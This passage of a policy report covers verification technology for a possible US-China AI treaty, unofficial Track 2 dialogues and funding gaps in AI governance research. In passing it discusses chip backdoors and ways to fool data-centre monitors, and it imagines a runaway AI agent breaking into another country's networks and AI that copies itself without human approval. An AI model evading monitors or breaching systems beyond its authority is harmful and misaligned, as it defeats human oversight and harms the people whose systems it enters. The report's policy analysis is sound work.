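Both allowances are guesses. The count also misses secret government work, Chinese researchers who don't publish in English, and people who wrote smaller papers, and it includes people who may have moved to other work since 2023. Adding whole organisations would count people who don't work on verifying agreements. Built In Vancouver's *AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI)* lists 14 employees, but its job advertisements are mainly for people to test and audit AI models. That work is useful for a treaty, but it isn't the same as checking what a foreign data centre does.

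Even the top of the range is only slightly more than GovAI's 40 full-time staff. Hardware engineers are probably a small minority, because most of the 49 authors come from universities and think tanks.

### What the money has paid for

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) are secure devices attached to AI chips that could check many different rules, so a new agreement wouldn't require new hardware. Funding for FlexHEGs was $4.1 million in 2024, according to an unconfirmed figure.

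Longview expected to award another $2–10 million through its 2025 call, which closed on 6 June. It preferred add-on mechanisms for existing Nvidia chips. It also asked for tamper-resistant enclosures, teams to attack the new mechanisms, and a research organisation to build FlexHEGs. The actual grants may have totalled more or less than the expected range.

If the 2024 figure is right and Longview stayed within its range, the two together came to $6.1–14.1 million. That would support 12 to 28 people for two years, assuming $250,000 per person a year for pay and equipment, which fits the estimate of the field's size.

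Equipment could easily use up such a budget. By IFP's figures, one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for testing prototypes tens of millions. The top of Longview's range would buy three racks and leave almost nothing for staff. A think tank can add a researcher for about $200,000 a year, but a verification engineer also needs hardware that they are allowed to damage.

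Public money has begun to reach related work. Granted AI (2026) reports that DARPA and the National Science Foundation announced AI Forge on 1 June 2026, a programme offering $750,000 to $3 million for university projects of up to a year. It funds work on AI problems that matter to national security, so a verification project might qualify but would have to compete with projects on other subjects. Nvidia's promised computing power for British research could also help, but researchers who are given chip-hours on a commercial cloud can't open a server and install a tap.

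IFP proposes a much larger effort, led by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and industry. A new consortium would set technical goals, pay research teams, provide shared hardware and eventually build a data centre where outsiders could verify all the computing. IFP also wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, about eight times its reported budget, though much of that would fund other work.

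### Why ordinary computer security leaves a gap

Engineers already build chips that enforce rules against their owners' wishes. Longview's examples are the iPhone, which Apple designed to block apps from outside its own store, and Nvidia graphics cards that slowed down when people used them to mine cryptocurrency. Nvidia also sells a feature, Confidential Computing, that protects a customer's data from the cloud company operating the chip.

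In all these cases, the party that wants the protection either makes the chip or trusts the company that does. Security specialists seldom have to assume that the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the cloud company and the user are all working together against the person checking, but a treaty inspector does. When a Chinese inspector visits an American data centre, the chip designer, cloud company and AI developer may all be American, and their government could order them to help it cheat. An American inspector would have the same worry about Chinese chips in a Chinese data centre.

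A hidden change to the chip's design (a backdoor) could make it sign a false log, which every check that relied on the signature would then accept. One possible defence is to scan a sample of finished chips and compare their circuits with the published design, but Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Another is to monitor the AI chip from outside instead of trusting it, though both countries would then need to be able to trust the outside device. This option is one reason for the interest in taps and sensors.

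A verification device doesn't have to be impossible to defeat. Longview distinguishes covert cheats, who will break the rules only if they expect to get away with it, from overt ones, who don't mind being caught. It wants to deter covert cheats and accepts that technology probably can't stop overt ones. If a state expelled the inspectors or smashed their equipment, the other side would at least have a warning. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation.

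### What has changed since 2025

In July 2025 Baker and colleagues reported that many of the technologies they described still had to be built or stress-tested. A few have since been built or stress-tested.

| Problem | Public work by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Network taps | A schematic design, and Amodo's pilot on one rack |
| Sensors outside the chip | Early experiments, including Kimpson's on one chip |
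| Attacks on complete systems | Lucid's tests with a government-funded team |
| Trusted clusters for analysis | Proposals |
| Enclosures that resist tampering | Longview Philanthropy's 2025 call for designs |
| Checking finished chips against their design | No prototype in IFP's or Amodo's accounts |

After the July 2026 letter from AI company employees, IFP wrote that most promising verification technologies are not yet working prototypes. Progress has been fastest on problems where one researcher with one chip could do useful work, and slowest on those that require a chip factory, a specialised laboratory or the cooperation of two governments. Unpublished or secret projects may have gone further.

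After prototypes, the next missing stage is adversarial testing, in which skilled people try to defeat the equipment. IFP suggests a competition in which each team would receive a small cluster, sign a mock agreement about how to use it, and win prizes for cheating without being caught or for proving that another team cheated. Contestants would have a reason to adapt their disguises to the detector, which Kimpson's experiment didn't allow. IFP suggests AI companies and national AI institutes, such as the American and British ones, as entrants. But if only allied teams took part, the Chinese government would learn little about whether it could trust the equipment.

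The next step is manufacturing. If each sealed enclosure holds a server with eight chips, a data centre with 100,000 chips needs 12,500 enclosures, and each has to allow for cooling and repairs. Both countries would have to be confident that no one tampered with the devices between the factory and the data centre. They might achieve this by running a joint production line, or each side could take random samples apart.

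Inspection procedures would cost the least to develop. They have to cover how much notice inspectors give, who repairs a broken tap, who supervises the recording of permitted work, and what happens after an alarm that might be a mistake. The International Atomic Energy Agency has decades of experience with similar questions about nuclear material, but AI inspectors have to establish what a machine did last month, which is different from weighing uranium as nuclear inspectors can.

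### Is it too early to build this?

Sceptics can reasonably ask why anyone should pay for inspection equipment when there is no agreement to verify. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire predicts that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety" and recommends narrow talks combined with maximum pressure through export controls. If he is right, a working network tap would change very little.

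Recent diplomacy partly supports both sides of this argument. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work in practice. The agreement also concerns weapons, for which Harack and colleagues expect verification to remain limited even after five years of effort. Officials were also discussing ways to share testing methods for advanced AI, but VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that an emergency channel they had discussed in September was not yet operating.

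A practical form of the objection is that engineers don't know which rule they are building for. Amodo asks companies and governments to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one claim. A device that distinguishes training from answering questions would be useful for a ban on training, but much less useful for a rule that permits training after a safety test. Chips also change quickly, so an enclosure designed for today's servers may not fit those in use when a treaty is signed.

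The case for starting anyway is that political will can appear faster than hardware can be developed. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which governments cooperated quickly on threats they had been slow to address. Better verification can also help to create political will. Harack and colleagues note that new ways to verify missiles helped to make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces possible.

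People inside the AI companies now make a similar argument. On 28 July 2026 they published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which eventually had more than 1,300 signatures. The signatories were worried about AI systems that take over AI research. They argued that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and that the US government should support an international effort to develop them (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Notebookcheck lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic later backed the letter as companies.

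The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter doesn't call for a pause. The letter is also vague about what the tools should be, and signing it required little of the signatories. A company could show more commitment by letting outside engineers install taps in one of its data centres, and IFP's proposed consortium would depend on that kind of cooperation.

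IFP is not convinced that a slowdown will be necessary, but it supports verification research because better tools would let governments in a crisis restrict one dangerous activity and leave the rest alone. Without them, governments that wanted a reliable agreement would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down whole data centres, and a plan to slow that one activity could turn into a general halt.

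IFP's plan could discourage China from taking part, because it also recommends tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment to extend America's lead. Chinese officials who already suspect that safety agreements are meant to keep their country in second place may see verification as part of that policy. Location checks would add to that suspicion, since their most immediate use is to enforce American export controls. They have strong support in Washington. The Chip Security Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee almost unanimously, according to the conference report *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026*. Joint research of the kind Shih and colleagues discuss is slower but might produce equipment that both countries would accept.

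Long lead times are the strongest reason to start early on work that is cheap and useful under many different rules, such as prototypes, adversarial tests and draft inspection procedures. A few tens of millions of dollars would be a large increase in funding for this field but a small expense for a government. The case for starting mass production early is much weaker, because until the two countries have at least settled what they want to limit, a factory could easily make thousands of devices that check the wrong thing.

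## Who runs and pays for Track 2 talks on AI, and do they change policy?

American and Chinese experts have met unofficially for years to discuss which uses of AI their governments might agree to limit. Think tanks and small non-profits run most of these Track 2 talks, and a session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000. Former officials describe cases in which a warning or an idea from unofficial talks reached government. There is much less public evidence that the talks on AI have changed either government's position.

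### The main series

Concordia AI counts 12 unofficial dialogues on AI between China and the West, so such talks are no longer rare. The count doesn't measure how often each group meets or how many people attend more than one dialogue. Four series have made enough information public to be described here.

| Subject | Conveners | Participants | Meetings | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and national security | Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) | Former officials and policy experts | Since about 2019 | Glossaries of AI terms; a joint statement by Fu Ying and John Allen |
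| International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) | Safe AI Forum | Senior AI scientists, with some policy experts | Four between October 2023 and July 2025 | A joint statement after each meeting |
| AI and biological risk | INHR, a non-governmental organisation, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) | Former officials, including the retired American general Jack Shanahan | More than one | Interviews with participants |
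| Digital economy, including AI | National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and China-U.S. Green Fund | Former officials, academics and people from industry | Eighth round in October 2025 | Joint recommendations |

Scientists bring technical knowledge to Track 2 talks, and former officials bring government contacts. At their 2024 meeting in Beijing, the IDAIS scientists agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. A retired general may be unable to judge how close AI systems are to doing that, but he knows which official to contact. The Safe AI Forum has since moved towards more detailed work, including the November 2026 paper on verification.

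The closed meeting in Thailand in May 2024 was probably part of the INHR–CACDA series.

### What a grant pays for

Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* gives the fullest public account of the funding. Founders Pledge made or advised on grants of $100,000 for the Brookings dialogue and €115,000 for an INHR–CACDA session on AI and biological risk. It also lists $100,000 for a US-China dialogue organised by Carnegie China and $200,000 for talks on nuclear weapons. For IDAIS, it recommends giving to FAR AI, a research non-profit that is the umbrella organisation for the series. Founders Pledge doesn't date these grants or say what other donors paid, so the $100,000 for Brookings may not be the full cost of its seven years of talks.

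In Founders Pledge's experience, a session costs $100,000 to $300,000, including hotel and conference rooms for a week and briefings before and afterwards. Suppose 20 people attend and ten of them fly in on business-class tickets at $5,000 each. The flights would cost $50,000, five hotel nights at $250 per person would cost $25,000, and meeting rooms, meals and interpreters could easily cost another $25,000. At these assumed prices, a $100,000 grant would leave nothing to pay anyone to plan the agenda or brief an official afterwards.

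Nearly every organiser and participant Founders Pledge interviewed insisted on meeting in person, although a video call would cost almost nothing. Chinese participants often read out prepared statements in the formal sessions and talk more freely over dinner or at the bar. Video calls are also easier to eavesdrop on. Founders Pledge also defends paying for good hotels and business-class flights, because senior people may not come without them. The people recommending the hotels also stay in them, so they have a personal interest in the advice, but the point about candour is believable.

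Participants tend to spend the early sessions of a dialogue finding out what the other side thinks, and only later can they work on a joint proposal. Two sessions a year for three years would cost $0.6–1.8 million. If all 12 dialogues in Concordia AI's count met twice a year at the same price per session, they would cost $2.4–7.2 million a year, less than the $11.9 million that GovAI spent in 2025.

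### Seven ways the talks could affect governments

Founders Pledge lists seven theories of how unofficial talks might influence states. The table puts them in plain terms, with examples that are partly historical and partly invented.

| Theory | How it would work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information and trust | Each side learns more about what the other can do and intends, so it has less reason to arm against an imagined threat | Soviet officials doubted that America had given up biological weapons, which may have encouraged them to expand their own programme |
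| Problem-solving | Experts work out technical and legal details for diplomats who lack the time or knowledge | Engineers look for a way to inspect AI chips without exposing a model |
| Expert communities | Participants learn about the technology and the rival country, then advise or join their governments | A former participant drafts a ministry's policy on AI |
| Support for official talks | Participants try out an idea that officials can later adopt or disown | An American suggests a deadline for reporting accidents and watches the reaction |
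| Insurance against political change | Unofficial talks continue when a new president or a crisis stops the official ones | The Brookings–Tsinghua talks went on while the governments held no AI talks |
| Attention | Respected people persuade officials in both countries that a danger deserves their time | Eminent scientists sign a joint statement |
| Crisis contacts | People who already know each other pass messages when official lines fail | A scientist phones a Chinese colleague about a suspicious training run |

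The Founders Pledge report rates attention as the strongest of the seven. A few meetings can reach influential people in two countries at once, including China, where a foreign foundation may be unable to pay for policy research directly. This argument was stronger a few years ago. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and AI was on the agenda, so neither government still needs a donor to draw its attention to the subject. Donors could still draw attention to narrower subjects, such as how to inspect a data centre.

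Some organisers believe that contact itself makes people less hostile. This theory grew out of research on racial prejudice, for example among students who shared rooms. A 2006 review of many studies found an average correlation of −0.215 between contact and prejudice, so contact accounted for less than 5% of the variation in prejudice (0.215² ≈ 0.046). Founders Pledge chose not to rely on the theory. That seems right, because an American admiral could become good friends with a Chinese one and still disagree with him about Taiwan.

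### From a remark to a government position

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Suppose that at a Track 2 dinner a Chinese participant remarks that Beijing would treat a break-in by a runaway American AI agent as an attack unless Washington explained it within an hour. Several things have to go right before the remark can affect American policy:

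1. The speaker knows what Chinese officials think and isn't just guessing or bluffing.
2. The Americans at the table understand the remark and see the technical problem in it, which is that an AI company may need days to trace an agent.
3. One of them soon gives an accurate account to an official who works on the incident channel.
4. The official finds the account credible, perhaps because an intelligence report or another dialogue supports it.
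5. The government hasn't yet settled its position, and the official can persuade the people who decide.

If each of these had a 70% chance of going right, the remark would change American policy about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). An agreement would also need a similar chain of events in Beijing. If that chain were equally likely and independent of the first, both would happen about 3% of the time.

One remark is therefore unlikely to achieve much, but a long series has better odds. If each of ten useful remarks had a 17% chance of getting through, there would be an 84% chance that at least one did. But this holds only if the failures are independent. If nobody in the American group can get an appointment with the right official, all ten remarks fail at the third step.

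For this reason Founders Pledge advises against funding talks that have no connection to policymaking, and asks organisers how they will pass on what they learn. Both sides usually assume that participants will brief their governments, even when no official is in the room. A former American official in the talks on AI and biological risk described debriefing old colleagues "over a beer" and hoped his Chinese counterparts did the same.

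### How strong is the evidence?

The Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, are the usual example of successful Track 2 talks. Around 1960, American and Soviet negotiators could not agree on how to tell a secret underground nuclear test from an earthquake. The Americans wanted to send inspectors, and the Soviets objected. Pugwash participants suggested sealed "black box" earthquake detectors instead. According to Founders Pledge, Jerome Wiesner, who advised President Kennedy on science, and Glenn Seaborg, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, considered this suggestion a breakthrough.

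Testimony from two senior officials is good evidence that the idea reached the government, though Wiesner had attended Pugwash himself. It is weaker evidence that the idea shaped the final treaty. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, so it did not need the black boxes. The proposal probably helped keep the talks going until the negotiators found an easier agreement.

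Pugwash's history also gives some reason to think that unofficial talks could work in China. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista traced how ideas moved from foreign scientists through their Soviet colleagues to the leadership. He found that centralised power could help, because an idea that won over the general secretary could overcome resistance from the military and industry. China also has a general secretary and a Politburo, but Xi may be much harder to reach than Gorbachev was, and Founders Pledge calls the comparison a major uncertainty.

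In a more recent case, some Chinese military officers apparently feared in 2020 that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, called his Chinese counterpart to reassure him. A former Pentagon policymaker told Founders Pledge that China had first raised its fears through unofficial dialogues with American institutions. The call is well documented, but the only evidence that unofficial talks played a part is this one anonymous interview. Sarah Beran's recollection about reopening military talks is also a single insider's account, although she gave her name.

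The Brookings–Tsinghua talks left more public evidence, because the two sides published definitions of terms such as "autonomy". The definitions show that the participants agreed on something. Evidence of influence on policy would be, for instance, an official text that used one of the definitions or a negotiator who said the glossary had prevented a misunderstanding. Founders Pledge says only that the shared terms "may influence" official talks. In 2026 the US and Chinese governments could not even agree on a name for the subject. The White House calls it "super intelligence", and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* shows that the Chinese foreign ministry still wrote "AI" after a summit at which, by the American account, both leaders had accepted the new term.

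The most important possible success of Track 2 talks is the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks had already come to the same view. However, a newsletter on Chinese AI safety, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the official talks in Geneva in May 2024. Ryan Hass, who takes part in the Brookings series, called the Geneva talks "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" on the Brookings podcast because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda.

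Both accounts could be partly right, since a bad first meeting can still start a useful negotiation. The United States had adopted the rule for its own weapons by 2022, so the change in 2024 was that China said the same in public. Chinese officials may have heard the argument from Tsinghua, American diplomats or their own generals. Without their account of the decision, nobody can say how much the unofficial talks contributed.

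The statistical evidence is also inconclusive. The political scientist Tobias Böhmelt compared attempts to mediate conflicts and found that combining official and unofficial talks was about 1.2 times as effective as official talks alone. Founders Pledge treats this as weak evidence. Governments may permit several kinds of talks mainly in conflicts that are already easier to resolve. If so, the extra talks would look effective even if they did nothing.

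The evidence is strongest for modest effects. Unofficial talks have probably conveyed warnings and technical ideas to receptive officials, but no one has shown that they produced an agreement on AI.

### Leaks, set speeches and lies

Some critics worry that American participants will give away more than they learn. One person told Founders Pledge that some dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security. Founders Pledge replies that this can be useful, since a message meant to reassure Beijing may get there faster through an intelligence report than through a professor's contacts. That argument is reasonable for statements about intentions but weak for technical knowledge, because many methods for making AI safer also make it more useful, and a detailed account of how to fool a sensor in a data centre would help a cheat as much as an inspector. Organisers can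 put such subjects off limits, but someone in the room needs enough technical knowledge to notice when the conversation gets close to them.

The set speeches are harder to avoid. A Chinese participant may need to state the official position in the formal session to be able to speak freely later. Founders Pledge sees this as a reason to pay for long dinners and to keep inviting the same people. But dinner conversation is also the hardest to report accurately, because it passes through one listener's memory and then a briefing, and the speaker can deny it.

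Participants can also lie. In one nuclear dialogue, Chinese delegates gave assurances that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan, but American planners could not safely rely on them. Founders Pledge recommends asking for evidence, questioning participants right after each session, and comparing what delegates say in different dialogues. It adds that even a dishonest delegation reveals information through its choice of members and the order in which they speak. It also mentions body language, but this is less reliable, because psychologists have found that people are barely better than chance at detecting lies from someone's manner.

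Comparing dialogues would be the most useful of these checks, but Founders Pledge describes coordination between them as "ad-hoc and highly limited". Exaggeration is a particular danger with AI because satellite images can expose an exaggerated claim about missiles but not one about software. If a Chinese scientist overstated how close a laboratory was to a breakthrough, and the Americans believed it, the meeting would have made an arms race more likely.

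Critics also complain that former diplomats dominate the talks and too few participants understand AI. Inviting more scientists, as IDAIS does, would add expertise, but scientists often lack access to officials. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists sometimes made up for each other's weaknesses. Evangelista found that the Americans might know the risks in detail but have little influence, while the Soviets knew less and were closer to power. Organisers of AI talks can't count on such a match, so they need some participants who can explain why a proposed test would fail and others who can get that explanation to a minister.

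The talks can be a political liability for attendees. Soviet and East German intelligence services funded and infiltrated Western peace groups, and a Reagan administration official called people in Pugwash "an unwitting tool of the Kremlin". Chinese officials may be just as suspicious of a meeting funded by an American foundation. Founders Pledge would prefer money from neutral countries or from several funders together. Organisers in the United States also have to make clear that they aren't negotiating for the government, since the Logan Act of 1799 makes some unauthorised negotiations a crime.

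### What is left to do now that the governments are talking?

Trump and Xi agreed to set up the official AI dialogue during Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May 2026. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about 18 weeks to begin. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng held the first dialogue in September, as part of trade talks in New York, according to a briefing by China's commerce ministry reported in 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

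Days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and create the channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House promised a meeting by November. The White House called this the first meeting, although the Chinese ministry had already counted one meeting.

It is unclear whether the November meeting took place. A Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave the date as 27 November. In early December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* said the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. It cited the South China Morning Post, which said Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at the Shenzhen summit.

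The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear exactly what they agreed. According to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". These rules are very different, since a drone that chose one target on its own would break the first but perhaps not the second. VOA found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). In the Chinese account, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reproduces, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control and did not refer to weapons.

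Unofficial experts could help here because they have time to work out the details. The incident channel has the same problem as the military agreement. An investor quoted in The Straits Times asked whether a stolen model, a break-in by an AI system or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer at each end. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wants the two countries to align their definitions and decide which incidents they must report.

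A Track 2 group could write 20 imaginary incidents and ask each side, separately, which ones it would report, to whom and how quickly. In one, an American company's AI agent might break into a Chinese power company's network by mistake; in another, the company might only suspect that its agent had done so. The answers would quickly show where the two sides disagree, and neither government would have to commit itself. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS, who takes part in the dialogue with Brookings, has suggested similar exercises and further work on shared terms. She considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and would rather start with narrow subjects.

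Joint work on tests for AI models would also help. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent says he expects the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai warns that China would not accept a passive role in a risk assessment system that the United States designed alone. If scientists from both countries drafted the tests together, Chinese officials would have less reason to reject them as American rules.

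The official dialogue also remains vulnerable to trade disputes because it began inside the trade talks, under two officials who lead them. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. If a later dispute ended the trade talks, the AI dialogue could end with them. A group of academics who had already worked through the 20 incidents could then keep the material up to date until officials returned to it.

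Unofficial talks are less likely to help produce a treaty soon. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Donors who want one may still think early discussions are worth funding, but a result would probably take years.

### Who is missing

Organisers need people who understand both China and AI well. Founders Pledge notes that Western governments are short of AI experts and even shorter of people who also know US-China relations. When a Chinese speaker calls for "controllable" AI, translation alone may not show whether they mean that engineers can switch the system off or that the state can censor it. A China scholar might miss the first meaning, and an engineer might miss the second.

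The easiest gap to fill is probably staff who work between meetings. They write up what participants said, arrange briefings, answer technical questions and prepare drafts for the next session. With the organisers' permission, one capable person could also compare notes from several dialogues and notice when delegates at different meetings made the same doubtful claim. That person would cost about $200,000 a year, as much as a think-tank researcher or a typical session. A grant for a single session won't pay for that, so donors would have to fund a year or more of mostly invisible work.

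American delegations may also be politically narrow. Founders Pledge sees a slight liberal bias in some dialogues and recommends including more people from the right. Any treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and an administration may ignore a briefing from people it regards as opponents. A Republican former official would be especially valuable in 2026 because the Trump administration is more likely to meet with one.

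Fewer series include other countries. Founders Pledge has supported two projects with American, Chinese and Russian participants, but one is about averting catastrophic war and the other is about space. Founders Pledge favours small meetings of the most powerful states, because agreement gets harder as more countries join, and because other states often copy what the powerful ones decide.

For some subjects, that approach leaves out people whose consent is necessary. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua CISS, wants to extend the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, which have their own arsenals and are not bound by what Washington and Beijing agree. Verification also depends on other countries, because Taiwanese factories make most of the advanced chips and a Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for producing them. Even if American and Chinese experts agreed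 on a way to track chips, the manufacturers might refuse to share their records. A larger dialogue would be slower and more expensive, so it makes most sense where a third country controls something the plan needs.

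## Where else is research capacity thin?

Outside verification and Track 2 talks, the evidence of a shortage is strongest for methods of auditing AI companies. The American government also seems to have too few AI specialists. The case for a shortage is weaker for research in other countries, where figures are scarce, and for the law of a future agreement, because many lawyers could learn the subject fairly quickly.

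### Four questions to ask about a shortage

A donor or official can test a claim that too few people work on a subject by asking:

1. Which decision needs the research, and when will somebody make it?
2. How much work would a useful answer take?
3. How many people are working on it now, and with what money?
4. Could existing organisations expand in time?

Suppose a regulator has to issue standards for AI audits in 18 months, and good advice would take six person-years of research. Two researchers who already work on the subject full-time will complete three person-years by then. A think tank could supply the other three by moving two more researchers onto the subject immediately. If it had to recruit instead, it would need three people if hiring took six months, because each would have only a year left, and six people if hiring took a year.

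Governments sometimes need expert advice sooner than new experts can be trained. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the government to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days. Officials could consult only people who already knew the subject, since no grant could have trained others by late November. Donors who want to help with the next such order have to fund experts before anyone knows what it will require.

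The estimate of how much work is needed is usually the least reliable number in the calculation. If the audit standards needed only three person-years, the two researchers could do the work alone and there would be no shortage.

### Why low spending proves nothing by itself

Some subjects get little money because they need little. Drafting a treaty clause costs much less than testing sensors on a rack of AI chips. Other subjects get little because nobody yet knows how to make progress on them, and more money might be wasted. People may also be doing the work under another name. A political scientist who studies why states leave treaties might be useful to AI negotiators but would probably not appear in any count of AI governance researchers.

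A subject may also lack grants because a funder's staff had no time to consider it. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, claims that for each grantmaker Coefficient doesn't hire, millions of dollars usually go unspent. Its author was recruiting for those jobs and so had reason to stress their importance. But if the claim is even partly right, a lack of grants doesn't show that Coefficient considered a subject and rejected it.

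### Comparing budgets

The largest recent grant in AI safety shows how easily budget comparisons can mislead. In July 2026 Resolution, a non-profit laboratory founded the month before, announced $160 million from Coefficient. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, *Resolution lands $160M commitment*, 2026). Resolution wants to use AI systems to speed up mathematical and experimental research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

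Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* states that $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and how much compute the laboratory needs. The two organisations went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks.

| Recipient or subject | Amount | Year | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | $11.9 million | 2025 | One organisation's spending in a year |
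| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | $4.1 million | 2024 | Grants for one kind of verification device, unconfirmed |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million (about $87 million) | Reported in 2026 | Annual budget, according to the press |
| Resolution | $160 million | 2026 | A commitment to one laboratory, partly conditional, with no stated end date |

A large funder is now willing to commit far more to a new technical laboratory than an established governance think tank spends in a year. Resolution's grant is about 13 times what GovAI spent in 2025. But Resolution won't necessarily be 13 times as large. If the guaranteed $108 million had to last four years, it would provide $27 million a year, or 2.3 times GovAI's spending. Some of that would pay for compute and for salaries well above non-profit norms, and Resolution plans to pass a small part on to other researchers.

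The grant is also 39 times the 2024 funding for hardware-enabled guarantees. This ratio is even less reliable, because it compares a multi-year commitment with one year's grants for a single kind of device. Adding the $2–10 million that Longview expected to award for hardware in 2025 lowers the ratio to between 11 and 26. Even a precise ratio wouldn't show how much money verification needs, or whether its few engineers could have spent more in 2024.

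Old figures are also a problem because funding is growing so fast. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. A funding shortage from 2024 may no longer exist.

### Published counts and lists of gaps

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that 49 organisations employ the equivalent of 500 full-time staff on non-technical AI safety, which includes policy, governance and advocacy. The total comes from a list of organisations and an estimate of the staff at each. It doesn't show how many of those staff are experts in any single subject, such as treaty law.

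The analysis gives the field's growth rate as about 30% a year, based on a straight line fitted to data from 2010 to 2025. But a straight line adds the same number of people each year, so the percentage falls as the field grows. If the field grew by 30% in the next year, from 500 people to 650, adding another 150 the year after would be growth of only 23%.

In 2022, the same researcher estimated that about 400 people worked on technical safety and governance combined. The 2025 total was 1,100. In a comment under *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, the researcher suspected that academic work had grown faster than new organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. If so, a list of specialist organisations would leave out many of the newcomers. A reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* similarly described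 the social science literature on AI governance as "gigantic".

Funders' lists of gaps are more specific but depend on personal judgement. lukeprog (2025), in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, wrote that perhaps most activities that would help the world handle advanced AI had no significant project behind them. The writer, who leads Coefficient's AI governance team, blamed a lack of promising applications. The post's examples include:

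- policy work in important but neglected countries
- systems for tracking and reporting AI incidents
- ways for companies and countries to calm a crisis
- technology for verifying AI treaties
- better security for AI developers

A funder sees who applies to it, but not everyone who works on a subject. Government engineers, company lawyers and Chinese academics may never apply to Coefficient. The post was also meant to attract recruiters who would look for founders, so a list of well-staffed subjects would not have served its purpose.

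In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to start new organisations. *Project Tailwind* refers to "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns", and each problem on its list has a Coefficient grantmaker who wants to fund a solution. Coefficient's *Build something important* qualifies this, noting that the list is far from complete and that people may already be working on some of the problems. A listing is therefore good evidence that Coefficient would fund more work on a problem, but it does little to show that nobody is working on it.

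Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* compares AI with other industries that can cause serious harm. Aviation has certification authorities and accident investigators, medicine has trial regulators, and finance has independent auditors and deposit insurance. The comparison helps identify missing institutions, but a donor can't create all of them. An aviation authority has the legal power to ground an aircraft, and a new non-profit would have no such power over an AI model.

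The grants on offer range from $200,000 for 9–18 months of planning to more than $200 million for an organisation ready to expand. The largest grants suit a laboratory, while a team of five treaty lawyers would need about $1 million a year at think-tank costs. The size of a likely grant is therefore a poor guide to the importance of the problem.

### Independent auditors

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. Each promised to have an independent auditor or evaluator check whether its safety controls work. A committee of the company's board would receive the results. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard notes that it does not name a common auditor or testing method.

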